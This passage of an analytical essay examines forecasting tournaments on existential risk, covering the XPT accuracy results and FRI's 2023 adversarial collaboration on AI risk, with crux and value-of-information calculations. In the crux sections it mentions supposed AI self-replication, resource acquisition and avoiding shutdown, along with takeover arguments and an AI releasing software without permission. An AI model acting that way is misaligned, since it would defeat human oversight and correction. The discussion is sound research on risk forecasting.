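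The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public evaluations of research, published two reviews of the tournament report in 2024. It later commented that its evaluators had wanted more statistical measures and inference. It also said, based on an AI-assisted comparison, that the journal version didn't add them.

### A search for confirming evidence

In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggested that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians piecing together clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people have limited reasoning ability and look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result.

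In support, they reported that people strongly concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and that these people overestimated others' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding fits the theory, since short-run forecasts will soon be checked against events. But it also fits a sincere belief that AI will look ordinary for some years and then become dangerous. Karger said in the interview that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line, so people who expect very different futures can make the same forecast for 2024.

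The second finding is harder to explain away, because participants had months to learn what the others thought. Still, someone who finds an argument convincing has some reason to expect that others will too, and a person whose friends mostly worry about AI will tend to overestimate how common the worry is. Familiarity also seems to have made some predictions more accurate. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting those of superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

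Both findings concern the worried side, but the superforecasters also barely moved. A search for confirming evidence may well explain part of the stalemate on both sides, but these data can't distinguish its effect from that of different priors. A better test would be whether the same people converge more on questions that resolve soon, but too few XPT participants gave both early and late forecasts on the short-run questions to run it.

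### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting each date separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

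Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

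The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios together would be a mistake, because the same rapid progress led to all four results. Scott Alexander had noticed an early sign of the pattern in 2023. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, but GPT-4 had probably already cost about $60 million.

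The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate about AI, where faster change occurred. Their lead on AI may reflect some general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject.

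Individual participants from both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributed this partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Accuracy had almost no connection with views of long-run risk, so the results gave neither side much reason to concede.

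With 38 outcomes known, researchers could in principle score the rationales with the 2022 formula, but they have few early forecasts on the short-run questions, so it is hard to work out how each rationale changed its readers' minds. Morris wrote in 2023 that the researchers planned to wait until the questions resolved and then study which kinds of argument went with accurate forecasts, and whether optimists or pessimists argued better. The institute's two 2025 summaries don't include persuasiveness scores or results from that planned research.

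## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

After the XPT, critics could still blame the stalemate on slow comment threads or on experts who argued their case badly. In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and only one subject, AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

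The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to give forecasts above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, recommended the first candidates for this group.

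The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. On the calls, the two people summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would change their beliefs about the long-run risk. The skeptics also read essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

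FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, with no bonus for being persuasive or accurate. The study therefore tests whether better conditions for explaining their views bring people closer to agreement, but it can't show whether paying for good explanations would do so.

### How far the forecasts moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

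| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typo, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed the change to the response of governments and the public. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability to an AI takeover that falls short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. So the debate could have been the main cause of the change for only about three of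 the 11.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the stalemate. The groups might not have engaged with each other properly, or they might have different expectations for the period up to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, or different worldviews.

### Understanding the other side

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's summaries of the skeptics' arguments mostly matched the skeptics' own: extinction requires many unlikely steps, killing everyone is hard, the case for concern is mostly theoretical, and people will have time to respond. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was unsolved, progress was fast, and competition would make companies careless.

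A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's list omitted its first claim, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission isn't trivial, because that claim is the reverse of the skeptics' own leading argument. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them, although seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

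Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that poor engagement does not explain the disagreement, which seems fair. Someone can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, but these participants had far more contact than those in the XPT and still ended up about 20 percentage points apart.

Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. None thought the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own. Nearly all the projects were published or close to publication, so the sample probably leaves out the worst failures.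 The scholars also had an advantage over FRI's participants, because they could run an experiment and look at the result.

### Measuring a crux

The collaboration used questions that would resolve by 2030 as the nearest substitute for an experiment. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose a few for about an hour's work each. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their forecast of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated each person's implied forecast if the answer was no, since the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the person's current forecast.

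Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to change her own forecast. Suppose she gives existential catastrophe a probability p, which would become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, and gives a yes the probability c. Then

VOI = c D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) D(p₀, p),

where D(a, b) is the same expected gain in log score as for a reader of a rationale who moves from b to the right probability, a. VOI is therefore the improvement she expects from learning the answer. (Rosenberg and colleagues use base-ten logarithms, which changes the units but not the percentages below.)

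In one example, a concerned participant starts with a 25% forecast of catastrophe and finds a crux with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The drop is worth 0.123 and the rise 0.006, so her VOI is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. If an oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, she would expect to gain 0.562, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle's answer.

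The median concerned participant's best question had the same value as that example, 5.3% of the maximum. For skeptics the figure was 9.5%. These figures probably overstate the questions' value, because taking each person's highest result from more than 30 quick guesses favors guesses that erred upward. The best 2030 question for the concerned group as a whole had a median value of 2.4%, and the best for the skeptics had 1.15%.

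Each group cared most about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. For the skeptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%. This could be deference to friends, but it's also sensible to expect people whose judgment you trust to change their estimates only if they learn something important.

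The median member of each group did not expect the answers to several commonly debated questions to change their forecast. These questions included whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Participants also disagreed about what much faster growth would mean. If world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten participants would become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

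### The best shared crux

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question is likely to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The disagreement between forecasts a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a), and VOD is the current disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known.

The best shared crux concerned METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The hour-long or ten-minute version of this question was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the median pair, under the aliases the researchers gave them.

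| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers weighted the two outcomes using a single probability of the finding, 22.2%, which they got by taking the geometric mean of the pair's odds. Expected disagreement then falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives the 21.48 points that they report, but that percentage doesn't apply to gaps in points. Averaging those gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the crux removes roughly one point.

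Nearly all of that point comes from Yael becoming less worried when METR finds nothing. It also depends on using the combined probability of a finding. Yael's own probability is 31.5%, at which her two possible forecasts average exactly 22.9%, and she expects no convergence. The gap shrinks because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, which lowers the combined probability and puts more weight on the outcome that reassures Yael.

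The same arithmetic can make a question look divisive. Another pair, Riley and Claire, forecast 30% and 0.0000001%. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while Claire's wouldn't change either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates, and Claire gave them 1%. The combined probability is under 5%, so Riley will probably become more worried and the gap will widen.

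Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the 2030 questions explain little of the disagreement. That is true of each question by itself, but they didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises together. If METR found these abilities and an AI had also begun writing and releasing better AI software without permission, the skeptics might change their forecasts much more than they would for either event alone.

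As of 2026, the METR question has four years left to run, unless a positive finding settles it sooner. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong thought one of its detailed criteria was much harder than the rest, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers if the model was built to run on specialized servers. One skeptic had the opposite worry, that a model might meet the conditions "only barely" and pose little danger. If METR announces a borderline result, the two groups could easily disagree about whether it counts.

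### A limit on expected updates

A skeptic can't consistently think that any crux is likely to raise her forecast by much. If she puts the risk at 0.1% but sees a 20% chance that she will later put it at 1%, her average future forecast is at least 0.2%, even if it falls to zero in every other case, so her current forecast should already be at least 0.2%. With a forecast of 0.1%, she can give herself at most a 10% chance (0.1/1) of later reaching 1% or more.

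The limit is much looser for someone who starts at 25%. She can, without contradicting herself, give a 75% chance that her forecast will fall almost to zero, as long as the remaining outcomes would leave her almost certain of catastrophe. This difference is one reason the expected convergence came from the concerned side.

The limit doesn't restrict how far people will actually move, since they may be surprised. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that people who dismiss the danger today will predictably become alarmed when they see more capable systems. This attitude is common, but the limit rules it out, so people who can foresee their alarm should raise their forecasts now.

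### The longer run

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics answered "never".

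At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median probability | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least one before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
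| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. (The figures for the separate periods don't add up to these totals because each is a separate median.) Much of the agreement comes from widening the set of outcomes as well as the period. Even before 2100, the skeptics put the probability of this wider set at 7.6%, more than 60 times their final forecast for existential catastrophe. Nobody has a track record on forecasts for the year 3000, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the similar totals.

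The groups' forecasts for extinction by 2100 differed much more on AI intentionally causing it than on humans causing it by misusing AI. The medians for AI intentionally causing extinction were 12% and 0.02%, a factor of 600. For human misuse of AI, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17.

Skeptics argued that an AI could have countless goals and that few of them would require killing everyone. One asked who would ever bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI might want the resources people depend on even if it didn't hate them, much as humans have reshaped most of the planet with little regard for other mammals. They also expected instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and freedom from interference.

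The skeptics also expected delays because robots might lag behind software, some important tasks might still need people, and businesses might be slow to adopt the technology. Their median probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not widely deploy it was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The difficulty of reaching the last survivors explains only part of the gap between the two groups. When the organizers asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median rose to 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%.

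### Theory and demonstration

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Both gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment would accept a theoretical solution to it. If that happened, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' wouldn't change. But the skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities.

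Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One asked whether the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only on AI might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory, while people who expect continuity can point to the past. A third answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that this one's failure to move good forecasters even to 1% or 2% is strong evidence against it. That evidence would be stronger if the forecasters had shown they could judge such arguments well over decades.

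The debate might have gone better if the participants had built explicit models instead of mostly exchanging prose arguments, which are hard to take apart and test. A model would break the forecast into steps and give each a number that the other side could inspect and change. Even a crude model helps locate the disagreement. If existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final forecast by its probability of powerful AI gives the probability of catastrophe once powerful AI exists, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 therefore explains almost none of the gap. A fuller model would divide the rest among disagreements about dangerous goals, failed safeguards and the difficulty of killing everyone.

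Models and written rationales take a lot of time, though, and these participants already had nearly 40 questions to answer. Bare numbers still show where people disagree, so researchers can see where an explanation is most worth having, and they let others see when opinion shifts. People can sensibly rely on weather forecasts without studying the reasoning because anyone can check the forecasters' record. Forecasters of extinction have no such record, so their readers have more need of a model.

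### Opinion since 2023

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a regular panel of experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards would be a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. FRI had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, and 264 panelists answered both times. By spring 2026, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups' averages fell by about half in nine months, without any organized attempt at persuasion.

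On some questions the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

The panel's higher score for impact may not mean that the 2023 skeptics now see more danger, though skeptics who asked for demonstrations might naturally respond to three years of better AI systems. This panel is a different and broader group than the 22 people who met in 2023, and its higher score could reflect benefits as easily as danger. In the same survey, about 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The 2023 skeptics also thought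 powerful AI was very likely this century, but put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in 800.
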